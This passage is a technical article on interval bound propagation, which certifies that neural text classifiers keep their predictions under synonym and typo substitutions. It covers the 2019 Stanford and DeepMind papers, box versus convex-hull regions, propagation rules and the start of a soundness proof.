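# Interval bound propagation over convex hulls of word substitutions

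## Word substitution attacks and what a certificate promises

Interval bound propagation over convex hulls of word substitutions is a method for proving that a text classifier will keep its answer when someone replaces words with synonyms. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Most current ones are neural networks, and a few synonyms can be enough to change their answers. The method takes a fixed list of permitted replacements for each word, encloses the numbers that represent those words in a region, and computes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity inside the network, layer by layer. If the limits on the final scores show that one class must score highest, no combination of permitted replacements can change the answer. Two groups brought the method to text in September 2019. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial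 Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, Stanford, 2019) applied it to synonyms, and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, DeepMind, 2019) applied it to synonyms and typing errors.

### From words to a margin

A neural network works on numbers, so the first step replaces each word w with a list of numbers, its embedding phi(w). Both 2019 papers started from GloVe, a public table that gives 300 numbers per word and places words that appear in similar contexts near each other. The embeddings then pass through a series of layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each (an affine step), and applies a simple function to each result. One common function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer produces a score for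 each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the scores favour the wrong class.

A proof of robustness uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If a review is positive and the network gives "positive" 2.1 and "negative" 0.4, the margin is 1.7 and the answer is right. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the answer is right as long as all nine are positive. A synonym swap can therefore change a right answer only by pushing some margin down to zero or below, so the proof must show that the minimum of every margin over all allowed swaps is positive.

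Four kinds of network appear in the early work, all small by today's standards. A bag-of-words model averages the embeddings of all the words, ignoring their order, and passes the average through a couple of ordinary layers. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same weights to every window of a few neighbouring words and pools the results over the whole text. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the text word by word, updating a running state, with multiplicative gates that control how much of the old state is kept. An attention model represents each word partly by a weighted average of other words, with weights that depend on how well the words match.

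### The attack

The attack behind the Stanford paper comes from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). The attacker can only submit texts to the classifier and read its scores. It uses a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 altered copies of the text. In each of up to 20 rounds, the algorithm mixes pairs of copies word by word, favouring those that push the score furthest toward the wrong class, and then swaps one more word in each mixture. On 1,000 film reviews from the standard IMDB dataset, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly, the attack changed the label in 97% of cases and replaced 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot", "kids" became "youngsters", and the label went from negative, with 78.0% confidence, to positive. Twenty volunteers then judged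 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment.

Retraining the classifier with 1,000 altered reviews added to its training data taught it to classify nearly all of those reviews correctly, but it was no harder to fool on new ones. Ordinary training still offers little protection. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) trained a CNN on the same reviews to 89.7% accuracy. Under three attacks, its accuracy on the reviews it had classified correctly fell to 0.6%, 2.6% and 1.4%.

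### Counting the combinations

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. The substitution set S_i contains the words allowed at position i, including the original. The attacker picks one word from each S_i, independently at every position, and may not insert, delete or reorder words. The perturbation space is the set of all texts the attacker can produce this way. For a text of L words, it contains |S_1| × |S_2| × … × |S_L| texts.

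Jia and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "made one of the best films". The set for "made" has three words (made, accomplished, delivered), the set for "best" has five (best, better, finest, nicest, good) and the set for "films" has four (films, movies, film, cinema). The other three words have no substitutes. The six-word phrase therefore has 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 versions, few enough to test one by one.

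Reviews are longer. Their substitution sets hold at most nine words each, so 33 positions with full sets give more than 10^31 texts. Jia and colleagues report a median of 10^31 combinations for an IMDB review and a maximum of 10^271. At a billion texts per second, classifying every combination for a median review would take some 300 trillion years.

Huang and colleagues restrict the attacker with a substitution budget, delta, the largest number of words (or characters) that may differ from the original. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film-review sentences, the largest perturbation space for synonyms has 49 texts at delta = 1 and 5,136 at delta = 3. For typing errors, where nearly every character is a possible target, it grows from 206 to 1,436,026. These spaces are small enough that Huang and colleagues could test every allowed text, which is infeasible for IMDB. This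 gave them each classifier's exact robustness to these changes, which they could use to evaluate attacks.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Attacks missed many errors that exhaustive search found. Huang and colleagues used adversarial training on a character-level classifier, so each training step included an altered text that an attack had just found. The attack was HotFlip, which uses the network's internals to choose its changes. When HotFlip attacked the trained classifier with up to three typing errors per sentence, the classifier still got 74.9% of the test sentences right. When Huang and colleagues tried every combination of up to three errors, only 25.8% stayed correct. The classifier had learned mainly to withstand HotFlip. For example, HotFlip found no successful change to "you've seen them a million times", but changing "seen" to "sern" changed the prediction from negative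 to positive.

The gap was much smaller for synonyms on the same sentences, 76.8% against 74.6%, presumably because there were far fewer combinations to miss. IMDB reviews have vastly more combinations. Attacks can also miss adversarial changes to images. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that survived a strong attack with ten restarts, although an exhaustive search found an equally small change that made the network classify it as a two.

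Results also depend heavily on the attack used. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) reports a classifier whose accuracy fell from 76.8% to 27.6% under one attack and to 5.8% under another. Part of that difference arises because the stronger attack changed almost twice as many words.

It helps, then, to keep three numbers apart.

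- Robust accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right under every allowed substitution. This is the number one wants, and for long texts nobody can compute it by enumeration.
- Attack accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a particular search for bad substitutions. Any search can overlook something, so attack accuracy is an upper limit on robust accuracy.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that no allowed substitution changes the correct answer. A proof method can miss texts that are in fact safe, so certified accuracy is a lower limit.

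When certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are close, they give a tight estimate of the model's true robust accuracy, which lies between them. For the best IMDB model of Jia and colleagues, they were 74.2% and 75.0% on 1,000 test reviews. Computing the certificates took 5 seconds, while the attack took over 3 hours. When the two figures are far apart, it is unclear whether the attack was too weak or the proof method too crude.

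The ordering holds only if the attack and the proof use the same substitution sets and count over the same texts. An attack that uses a different thesaurus can push accuracy below the certified figure without contradicting it. Papers also use the terms loosely. In the abstract of *S-GBT*, Bouri and colleagues report a gain of up to 23.4% in "certified robust accuracy", but the experiments behind that number measured accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on robust accuracy. They also counted only texts that the classifier already classified correctly, which is why one of their networks can score 79.4% on unmodified reviews and 92.3% under attack.

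### Sound and complete

A verifier takes a network and an input and answers either "verified" or "not verified". It is sound if it never certifies an input that an allowed substitution can break, and complete if it certifies every input that no allowed substitution can break. Enumerating the whole perturbation space is both sound and complete, where feasible. An attack is not a verifier because failing to find a substitution that breaks the input does not prove that none exists, though a successful attack does prove that the input is not robust.

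*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, points out that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the network grows. Interval bound propagation is fast and sound but not complete. It computes a lower bound on the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation space. If the bound is 0.3, the true smallest margin is at least 0.3 and the text is certified. If the bound is −0.2, either some combination of synonyms flips the answer, or the smallest margin is positive and the bound is too pessimistic. The calculation cannot distinguish these two cases, so the text is not certified.

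A certificate holds against every attacker who substitutes words from the given sets, even one who knows all the weights and has unlimited time. But it applies only to one text, one trained network and one choice of substitution sets, and it does not cover insertions, deletions or paraphrases of whole sentences. If the sets include words that change the meaning or omit an obvious synonym, the proof is still valid but less useful, so much depends on how the sets were built.

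### How the 2019 papers built their sets

Jia and colleagues adapted the substitution sets of Alzantot and colleagues, which come from counter-fitted embeddings. These are word vectors that other researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. In ordinary embeddings, "good" and "bad" tend to be neighbours because they appear in similar sentences. For each word, Jia and colleagues took up to eight nearest neighbours within a maximum distance. They used the counter-fitted vectors only to make these lists, and the classifier uses different embeddings.

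A second filter uses a language model, which estimates how probable a stretch of text is, to check whether a replacement fits its context. The model scores the original word together with the six words on either side, then scores the same stretch with the replacement. The filter rejects the replacement if the log probability drops by more than 5. Jia and colleagues applied this filter only at test time and trained against the unfiltered lists, so that the classifier would not adapt to the quirks of one language model.

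In the 2018 attack, each swap changed the context for the next, which could allow or rule out other replacements, and the algorithm could replace the same word repeatedly until the meaning drifted. Jia and colleagues instead fixed every S_i in advance, relative to the original text, and allowed only one replacement per position. These restrictions make the perturbation space a simple product of sets, which the method requires.

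The lists are reasonable but far from perfect. In the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "worst" has become "toughest", and a "really bad Christmas movie list" has become a "really wicked" one, which some readers would take as praise. The volunteers' 92.3% does not fully validate these lists either, because the volunteers judged reviews with at most a fifth of the words changed, whereas Jia and colleagues let every word with a substitute change at once.

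Giving all the words in a synonym group the same embedding would make swapping them harmless, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that, because neighbours of neighbours chain together, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary would fall into a single group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier could then hardly tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They also deleted all words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary from the reviews, because those words have no substitutes and a network could be certified by relying on them alone.

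Huang and colleagues took their synonym pairs from PPDB, a large database of paraphrases, and kept only pairs that agree in part of speech. For the character-level classifiers, they modelled typing errors by allowing each character one possible replacement, a neighbouring key on an American keyboard.

### From pixels to words

Pushing intervals through a network comes from interval arithmetic, and it was first used in training neural networks for image classification. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, trained certifiably robust networks with abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that computes with whole sets of possible values. In October 2018 Gowal and colleagues showed that the simplest version, which uses one interval per number, could compete with much more elaborate methods with careful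 training. Four of them, including Gowal, also worked on the DeepMind text paper a year later. That paper and the Stanford one were independent, and both were presented at the same conference in Hong Kong in November 2019.

Intervals suit images well because the usual attacker may make each pixel a little lighter or darker, which gives every input number a lower and upper limit. Word substitutions have no such built-in limits. "Best" and "finest" are separate points in a 300-dimensional space with no range of words between them, so both teams had to find a way to represent a small set of such points with intervals.

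## From a list of synonyms to a region

Both 2019 teams obtained their intervals by replacing the separate points of the substitution set with a larger region that contains them and has a simple description. They then tried to prove that the classifier's prediction stays the same everywhere in that region. This keeps the method sound, but the region also includes points that don't correspond to any word, and these can prevent the method from certifying safe texts. The number of safe texts affected depends on the region's shape and where in the network it is defined.

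### Word points, hull and box

The embeddings of the words in S_i are at most nine points in a 300-dimensional space. Their convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all of them. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The hull of two words is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle, unless the three lie on one line.

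A more useful description is that the hull consists of all weighted averages of the words, as Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, write it:

conv(S_i) = all points Σ λ_w phi(w), where every weight λ_w is at least 0 and the weights sum to 1.

Putting the whole weight on one word gives back that word, and equal weights on two words give the point halfway between them.

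Around the hull lies the box. Jia and colleagues define it one coordinate at a time. For position i and coordinate j,

l_ij = the minimum of phi(w)_j over all w in S_i, and u_ij = the maximum of phi(w)_j over all w in S_i.

The box contains every point whose coordinates all fall within these limits. With 300 coordinates, describing the box takes 600 numbers per position, however many words the set has. If a word has no substitutes, its lower and upper limits are equal and the box is a single point. This is true of the 24,389 words that have no neighbours in the 50,000-word vocabulary of Jia and colleagues.

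The words and their hull have the same smallest box. Any box that contains the words also contains their hull, because an average of several numbers cannot fall below the smallest or rise above the largest, and any box that contains the hull contains the words. So if one draws the box straight away, starting from the hull makes no difference. The hull is useful only when the network does some computation before one draws the box.

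Another candidate is a ball around the original word. Dong and colleagues point out that earlier work on training text classifiers used balls of a fixed radius, which can leave out some synonyms. That may be tolerable for training but not for a certificate, since a proof about the ball would not cover a synonym outside it.

### What the box adds

An invented example with two coordinates, d1 and d2, shows where the box loses information. The substitution set is good, fine and great, and the next layer may compute either the sum or the difference of the coordinates.

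| | d1 | d2 | d1 + d2 | d1 − d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| fine | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| great | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Range over the words | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.4, 1.2] | [1.0, 2.6] | [0.2, 0.2] |
| Range over the box | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.4, 1.2] | [1.0, 2.6] | [−0.6, 1.0] |

The box gives exact bounds on the sum. The lowest value is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, at "fine", and the highest is 1.4 + 1.2 = 2.6, at "great". Its bounds on the difference are much too wide. All three words give exactly 0.2, but the box also contains the corners (0.6, 1.2), where the difference is −0.6, and (1.4, 0.4), where it is 1.0. Neither corner is a word or an average of words.

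The three words lie on a straight line along which d1 and d2 rise together, and their hull is the segment joining "fine" and "great". "Good" is the midpoint, so deleting it from the set would change neither the hull nor the box. The box bounds each coordinate separately, so it includes points outside the hull, such as the one where d1 is at its lowest and d2 is at its highest. If the classifier's margin were d1 − d2, it would stay at 0.2 under every substitution and the text would be robust, but the box's lower bound of −0.6 would be too loose to certify it.

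### Eight dimensions against three hundred

The mismatch is worse in a real embedding with 300 dimensions. Two points span a line, three span at most a plane, and nine span at most eight dimensions, so the hull of nine words has at most eight dimensions. The box usually has some width in all 300, since nine different words will seldom all have exactly the same value in any coordinate.

As with d1 − d2 in the example, all nine words then have the same value along each of at least 292 independent directions, but the box generally has a nonzero width there. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the nine words were random points whose 300 coordinates varied independently, each with the same normal distribution. Their spread along any direction of length 1 would, on average, equal one side of the box. The box's width along that direction is its side multiplied by the sum of the absolute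 values of the direction's weights, which is typically about 14 in 300 dimensions. A feature that measures a typical direction would therefore get an interval some 14 times too wide. Real synonyms are not random points, and a trained network does not pick random directions, but a gap of that order is enough to exceed most margins.

Dong and colleagues measured the excess on GloVe vectors. They projected the vectors to two dimensions, took substitution sets of equal size, and drew the hull, the smallest box and the smallest ball around each set. On average the hull covered 29.2% of the area of the box and 8.4% of the area of the ball. The projection hides most of the effect, because the hull of nine points can easily cover much of a two-dimensional box. As Dong and colleagues note, the unnecessary volume of the box can grow exponentially with the dimension of the embedding. But volume makes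 the box look worse than it is, because a certificate depends on the width of the intervals. Widening every side of a 300-dimensional box by a tenth multiplies its volume by more than a trillion but widens the interval of any linear feature by only a tenth.

Work on whole-sentence embeddings faces the same trade-off. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes boxes around groups of sentences as imprecise and convex hulls as more precise. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022) describes an attempt to compute the convex hull of all the training sentences in one class. This was infeasible because of the running time in high dimensions, so the paper uses boxes instead, rotated to fit the data better.

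### Why the hull is free for a linear function

The hull of a substitution set can be described by listing its corners, without computing its faces. The corners are all vectors of words already in the set.

Take a linear feature with a constant added, f(z) = a·z + b, where a is a list of weights and b a number. Its value at a weighted average of words is the same weighted average of its values at the words:

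f(Σ λ_w phi(w)) = Σ λ_w f(phi(w)).

The constant b is unchanged because the weights sum to 1. The right-hand side is an average of at most nine numbers, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The minimum and maximum of f over the hull therefore occur at words. Computing f for each word and keeping the lowest and highest results gives the exact range over the hull's infinitely many points. In the example, d1 − d2 has the range [0.2, 0.2].

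Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, also apply this argument to attacks that change a few pixels of an image. The set of images such an attacker can reach is not convex, but a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over that set as over its convex hull. Bounds over the hull were much tighter than bounds over the surrounding box, and they made an exact verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen remark that their results also apply to text classifiers when an attacker replaces a few words.

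The lowest and highest outputs still occur at words after an activation function is applied, as long as the function is monotone, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are all monotone. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(d1 + d2 − 1.5). Before the ReLU, "good" gives 0.3, "fine" gives −0.5 and "great" gives 1.1. After it, they give 0.3, 0 and 1.1, so the neuron's exact range over the hull is [0, 1.1].

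Huang and colleagues built their method on this fact. If the first layer of the network is affine with a monotone activation, they run every corner of the hull through that layer and take the minimum and maximum of each output, so they form a box only after the layer, around its outputs. Their corners are whole sentences with one word changed, pushed outward to allow for several swaps, but the reasoning is the same.

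These limits are exact for each of the layer's outputs separately, but not for all of them together. Suppose the first layer merely copied d1 and d2, and the second layer subtracted them. The limits after the first layer would be exact, [0.6, 1.4] and [0.4, 1.2], but the limits after the second would still be [−0.6, 1.0]. Moving the box one layer later therefore prevents it from loosening the limits at the first layer, but not at the second.

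Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, extended the approach to other changes that preserve the length of a text, such as swapping neighbouring letters. They used intervals because computing with general convex regions can take time exponential in the number of dimensions, whereas intervals need only a few passes through the network. Their version needs an affine first layer that receives the whole text at once, so it does not cover recurrent networks such as LSTMs. Jia and colleagues could handle LSTMs because they used a separate box at each position.

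### From one position to a whole text

The network receives a text as one long list of numbers, made by joining the embeddings of its words. The perturbation space is the product of the substitution sets, and its convex hull is the product of the convex hulls of those sets.

*Continuity of convex functions* (Ribeiro, 2019) gives a short proof for two sets, which can be repeated to cover any number. One direction is immediate, because a weighted average of pairs averages the first members and the second members separately. For the other direction, any point in the hull of position 1 can be combined with any point in the hull of position 2 by multiplying their weights. For example, if the first point is half "good" and half "great", and the second is a quarter "film" and three quarters "movie", then "good film" and "great film" each get weight 0.125, and "good movie" and "great movie" each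 get 0.375. These weights sum to 1, and the weighted average of the four two-word texts has the desired point at each position.

The region can be described compactly even though it has a huge number of corners. For a text with 33 positions and nine possible words at each, 297 word embeddings describe all 9^33 corners.

The convex hull also makes bounds on the first layer quick to compute. In a convolutional network, a neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a window of neighbouring words. The sum splits into one part per position, and the attacker chooses each word independently, so the smallest possible total is the sum of each part's smallest value. For a window of five positions with nine words each, this takes 45 small calculations, compared with 59,049 to test every combination.

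Adding a second position to the example shows the gain. This position can hold film at (0.5, 0.1) or movie at (0.3, 0.2), and a neuron sums d1 − d2 over both positions. The first position contributes 0.2 for every word, and the second contributes 0.4 for film or 0.1 for movie. The true range over all six word pairs is therefore [0.3, 0.6]. Calculating the range at each position from its words and adding the results gives exactly this range, whereas first drawing a box around each position's words gives [−0.5, 1.4].

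### How long the box can wait

Jia and colleagues state the general rule in a footnote. The box can be formed after the model has processed each word independently, but it must be formed before the model combines information from several words.

As long as the network processes each position separately, position i has only |S_i| possible inputs, so one can run them all. If S_i contains nine words, the minimum and maximum over the nine outputs are exact bounds on each output coordinate. The processing can be non-affine, use non-monotone activations and have many layers, because only the words themselves are run, not averages of them. Once the network mixes positions, the numbers of choices at those positions multiply, and enumeration is no longer feasible.

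In a bag-of-words model, the first step that combines words is the average over all of them. Averaging is linear, so intervals pass through it without loss for each coordinate taken alone. One could apply a deep network to every word separately before the average and lose nothing until the layer after it. This requires running that network once per candidate word, and words cannot interact within it. An LSTM is less suited to this approach because, from the second word on, its running state already depends on earlier words.

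Jia and colleagues used the freedom for a single extra layer. Their models do not take the pretrained GloVe vector directly as the embedding. They define

phi(w) = ReLU(g(pretrained vector of w)),

where g is a linear transformation that the network learns during training, the same one for every word. The box goes around the outputs phi(w), not around the GloVe vectors.

A suitable g can remove the problem in the three-word example. Let g turn (d1, d2) into (d1 + d2, d1 − d2). The words become (1.8, 0.2), (1.0, 0.2) and (2.6, 0.2), and the ReLU leaves them unchanged because all the coordinates are positive. Their smallest box is [1.0, 2.6] in the new first coordinate and exactly 0.2 in the second. This box coincides with the words' convex hull because g has lined the words up parallel to the first axis. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* applies the same idea in a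 different way, using rotated boxes.

The order of the box and the layer matters. If one drew the box around the original vectors and then pushed it through the same layer, the second coordinate would get [−0.6, 1.0], which the ReLU would cut to [0, 1.0]. Most of the looseness would remain, even with the right weights. Jia and colleagues tested leaving the layer out and putting the box before it, and with either mistake their convolutional network lost much of its certified accuracy.

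One learned layer cannot do this perfectly for every word, because the same transformation applies to the substitution sets of the entire vocabulary, and one that lines up the synonyms of "good" may skew those of "film". The training loss of Jia and colleagues includes the bounds, so training pushes the layer toward a compromise. The ReLU can also remove differences between synonyms. If a coordinate is negative for every word in a set, the ReLU sets it to zero for all of them, which also discards anything useful the coordinate held.

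### What the hull itself costs

So far the hull has looked better than the box, but for some functions the margin is negative inside the hull even though it is positive at every word. Suppose two words lie at −1 and +1 on a line, and the margin is |x| − 0.5. Both words have a margin of 0.5, so the classifier is right whichever one the attacker picks, but halfway between them, at x = 0, the margin is −0.5.

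The network does output −0.5 at that point, and the point is in the hull. Even an exact verifier with unlimited time would therefore find that the answer fails somewhere in the hull. It would not certify the text, even though no substitution can change the answer.

Such a function is easy for a network to represent, since |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Interval propagation gives each ReLU neuron the range [0, 1], which matches its values at the words. Adding the two ranges in the next layer gives [0, 2], because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that only one neuron can be positive at a time. The margin's computed range is therefore [−0.5, 1.5], while its exact range over the hull is [−0.5, 0.5]. The intervals loosen only the upper limit, which a certificate does not use, and the lower limit of −0.5 comes from the hull.

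The example also shows where checking only the words stops being enough. The function |x| is convex, which means its value at an average of points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Ribeiro's note states this property for any number of points. The maximum of a convex function over the hull is therefore still at a word, but its minimum can lie anywhere in between, and a certificate depends on the minimum of the margin.

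It is hard to tell from a one-coordinate example how often trained text classifiers have such a dip between two synonyms. But most points in the hull certainly don't correspond to any word. Dong and colleagues observe that a point with weight on more than one word very probably matches no real substitution, so when they search the hull for adversarial inputs, they add a term that pushes the weights toward a single word. A verifier that uses the hull can't do this, because it must cover the whole hull. Certified training over the hull therefore requires more than robustness to synonyms. The network must also classify correctly at every blend of "good" and "great", even though no input text produces these blends. Both shapes remain in use, and the 2026 overview of defences by Bouri and colleagues lists boxes for interval bounds and convex regions of synonyms for adversarial training.

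The rule of Jia and colleagues also avoids this loss for computations on one word at a time. If the network computes |x| − 0.5 separately for each word before the box is formed, both results are 0.5. The box is then the single point 0.5, because the midpoint is never used.

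## Carrying the intervals through the network, and why the result is sound

Once every number entering the network has a lower and an upper limit, the method computes intervals through the network in the order the network itself computes. The network repeats a few kinds of operation, and each kind has a rule that takes the intervals of its inputs and returns an interval for its output. The last interval is for the margin, and the method certifies the text if that interval's lower limit is above zero.

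### Affine steps and activations

A neuron computes w·x + b, where each input x_j lies in [l_j, u_j]. The output is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Swapping the limits gives the smallest output. Both extremes occur at corners of the box formed by the input intervals, so for a single neuron the resulting interval is exact over that box.

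Done literally for a whole layer, this takes four matrix multiplications. Gowal and colleagues need only two, because they describe each interval by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. For a layer with weight matrix W and constants b,

new centre = W c + b, new radius = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. The new limits are the centre minus and plus the radius. For the box around "good", "fine" and "great", d1 has centre 1.0 and radius 0.4, and d2 has centre 0.8 and radius 0.4. A neuron computing d1 − d2 gets centre 0.2 and radius 0.8, which is the interval [−0.6, 1.0] from before.

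A monotone activation σ is simpler still. Its lowest and highest outputs come from its lowest and highest inputs, so [l, u] becomes [σ(l), σ(u)]. Software therefore switches between centres and radii for the affine steps and lower and upper limits for the activations.

Some activations are not monotone. GELU, common in recent language models, falls to about −0.17 for slightly negative inputs before it rises, so the bound computation must check the turning point as well as the two ends of the interval. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, note that intervals still take little computation for any activation made of finitely many rising and falling pieces.

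### Products, dot products and softmax

These two rules are enough for a bag-of-words model or a CNN. Jia and colleagues added rules for the operations that LSTMs and attention models also need.

The first is the product of two numbers that both vary. If one factor is fixed, the product is linear in the other, so its extremes lie at the ends of the other factor's interval. This holds whichever factor is fixed, so the extremes of the product are among the four products of end points. For [−1, 2] × [3, 4] these are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8].

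A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Unlike in an affine step, neither list consists of fixed weights. The interval of the dot product is the sum of the intervals of the separate products.

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The weight of word c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all words j. This weight rises with the word's own score and falls with every other score. It is therefore largest when z_c is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits:

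upper limit = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ_{j≠c} exp(l_j)).

Swapping l and u gives the lower limit. If the three scores lie in [1, 2], [0, 1] and [0, 1], the first word's weight lies in [0.33, 0.79] and the other two weights each lie in [0.09, 0.42].

Evaluating this formula directly can overflow, since even exp(89) is too large for the usual 32-bit format. Jia and colleagues therefore bound the logarithm of the weight and exponentiate at the end. This is valid because the exponential is monotone. The standard way to compute the logarithm of a sum of exponentials stably is to subtract the largest score before exponentiating and add it back after taking the logarithm.

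One complication remains. The sum in the upper limit leaves out a different word for each c, which makes it awkward to compute for all words at once. Jia and colleagues rewrite the denominator as

exp(u_c) − exp(l_c) + Σ_j exp(l_j),

so that a single sum serves every word. They then need the logarithm of exp(u_c) − exp(l_c), which equals u_c + log(1 − exp(l_c − u_c)). When the interval is narrow, the last exponential is close to 1 and the subtraction destroys most of its digits. When the interval is wide, the exponential is close to 0 and disappears next to the 1. Standard libraries have an accurate function for each case, and the code switches between them when the width of the interval is log 2, about 0.69. The lower limit involves no such subtraction and needs only an ordinary stable sum.

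### An LSTM gate and an attention layer

Each gate in an LSTM is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and an output carried over from the previous word. The update for one entry of the running state is

new state = forget gate × old state + input gate × candidate,

where the candidate is a new value computed from the same inputs. Each part has a rule. Suppose the affine step inside the forget gate gives [−1, 1]. The gate applies a sigmoid, a monotone function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and this gives [0.27, 0.73]. If the old state lies in [−2, 3], the four corner products give [−1.46, 2.19] for the part that the network keeps. If the input gate lies in [0.5, 0.8] and the candidate in [−0.5, 0.5], their product lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. The new state then lies in [−1.86, 2.59], and this interval enters the calculation for the next word,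 so any looseness carries over.

Attention combines all the rules. Jia and colleagues tested an attention model on SNLI, where the classifier must decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change words only in the second sentence. The network scores each pair of words, one from each sentence, with a dot product and uses softmax to turn the scores into the weights of its averages. Computing the intervals therefore takes a sum of products for each score, the softmax rule for each weight, and another sum of products for each average.

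That last step loses the constraint that the true weights sum to 1. Suppose the three words scored above all have the value 10 in some coordinate. Any weighted average of them is 10, but the interval rules add up three separate products and return [5.1, 16.3].

### The margin

The obvious way to finish is to subtract the upper limit of the rival class's score from the lower limit of the correct class's score. Huang and colleagues describe the worst case this way, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit.

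This subtraction can fail to verify a prediction that is robust. Suppose the last layer receives a single number h in [1, 2] and computes 3h for the correct class and 2h for the rival. The margin is 3h − 2h = h, which is at least 1. But the separate intervals are [3, 6] and [2, 4], and subtracting them gives a lower bound of 3 − 4 = −1, because it uses h = 1 for the correct class and h = 2 for the rival.

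Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last affine layer. If w_y and w_k are the weights for the correct class and the rival, the margin is an affine function with weights w_y − w_k. Its radius is |w_y − w_k| r, whereas the radii of the separate intervals add up to (|w_y| + |w_k|) r. The merged radius is never larger, because |a − b| is at most |a| + |b|. The two are equal only where the weights have opposite signs or one of them is zero. Merging helps most when the two class scores depend on the same features in similar ways.

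Later work routinely starts from score differences. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, define the verification task by the smallest score difference and build the training loss on a lower bound for it. They also report that the best current training methods for certifiable image classifiers still use interval bounds, although these bounds are comparatively loose.

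A classifier with two classes often has only one score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The film-review models of Jia and colleagues work this way. Since there is no second score to subtract, the margin is the score itself, with its sign flipped for negative reviews.

### A robust text that fails the test

We can now carry the three-word example through a small network. The hidden layer computes two numbers, h2 = d1 + d2 and h3 = d1. The output is a single score, ReLU(h2) − ReLU(h3). The review is positive, so the classifier is right whenever the score is above zero.

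| | good | fine | great | interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | [0.6, 1.4] |
| d2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | [0.4, 1.2] |
| h2 = d1 + d2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | [1.0, 2.6] |
| h3 = d1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | [0.6, 1.4] |
| score | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | [−0.4, 2.0] |

The real scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 1.2, so no substitution changes the answer. The interval for the score runs from 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4 to 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.0. Its lower limit is negative, so the method does not certify the text.

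The lower limit of −0.4 is too loose because d1 feeds two neurons. Reaching it would require d1 = 0.6 in h2 and d1 = 1.4 in h3, and no word has both values. The box around the words is tight enough for a certificate. Both h2 and h3 are positive everywhere in it, so the ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and the score is (d1 + d2) − d1 = d2, which is at least 0.4. Running the words through the hidden layer before drawing the box, as Huang and colleagues do, gives the same intervals for h2 and h3 and therefore the same −0.4.

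Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) isolate this step in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They break a network into elementary operations, one of which copies a number, x → (x, x). The two copies are always equal, so the true outputs form a diagonal line, but the interval rule returns the full square around it. They also give a small network that is robust on each of three neighbouring input ranges, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] for all three and so cannot prove robustness on any of them.

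### The proof of soundness

Wide intervals lead to fewer certificates but never to a false one. The proof is by induction over the computation graph, which has one node for each number the network computes and an arrow from each number to the ones that use it. The graph has no loops, even for an LSTM, which unrolls into L copies of the same step for a text of L words. The nodes can therefore be listed so that each comes after all the nodes it depends on.

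The claim is that, for every text in the perturbation space, the value the network computes at each node lies in that node's interval.

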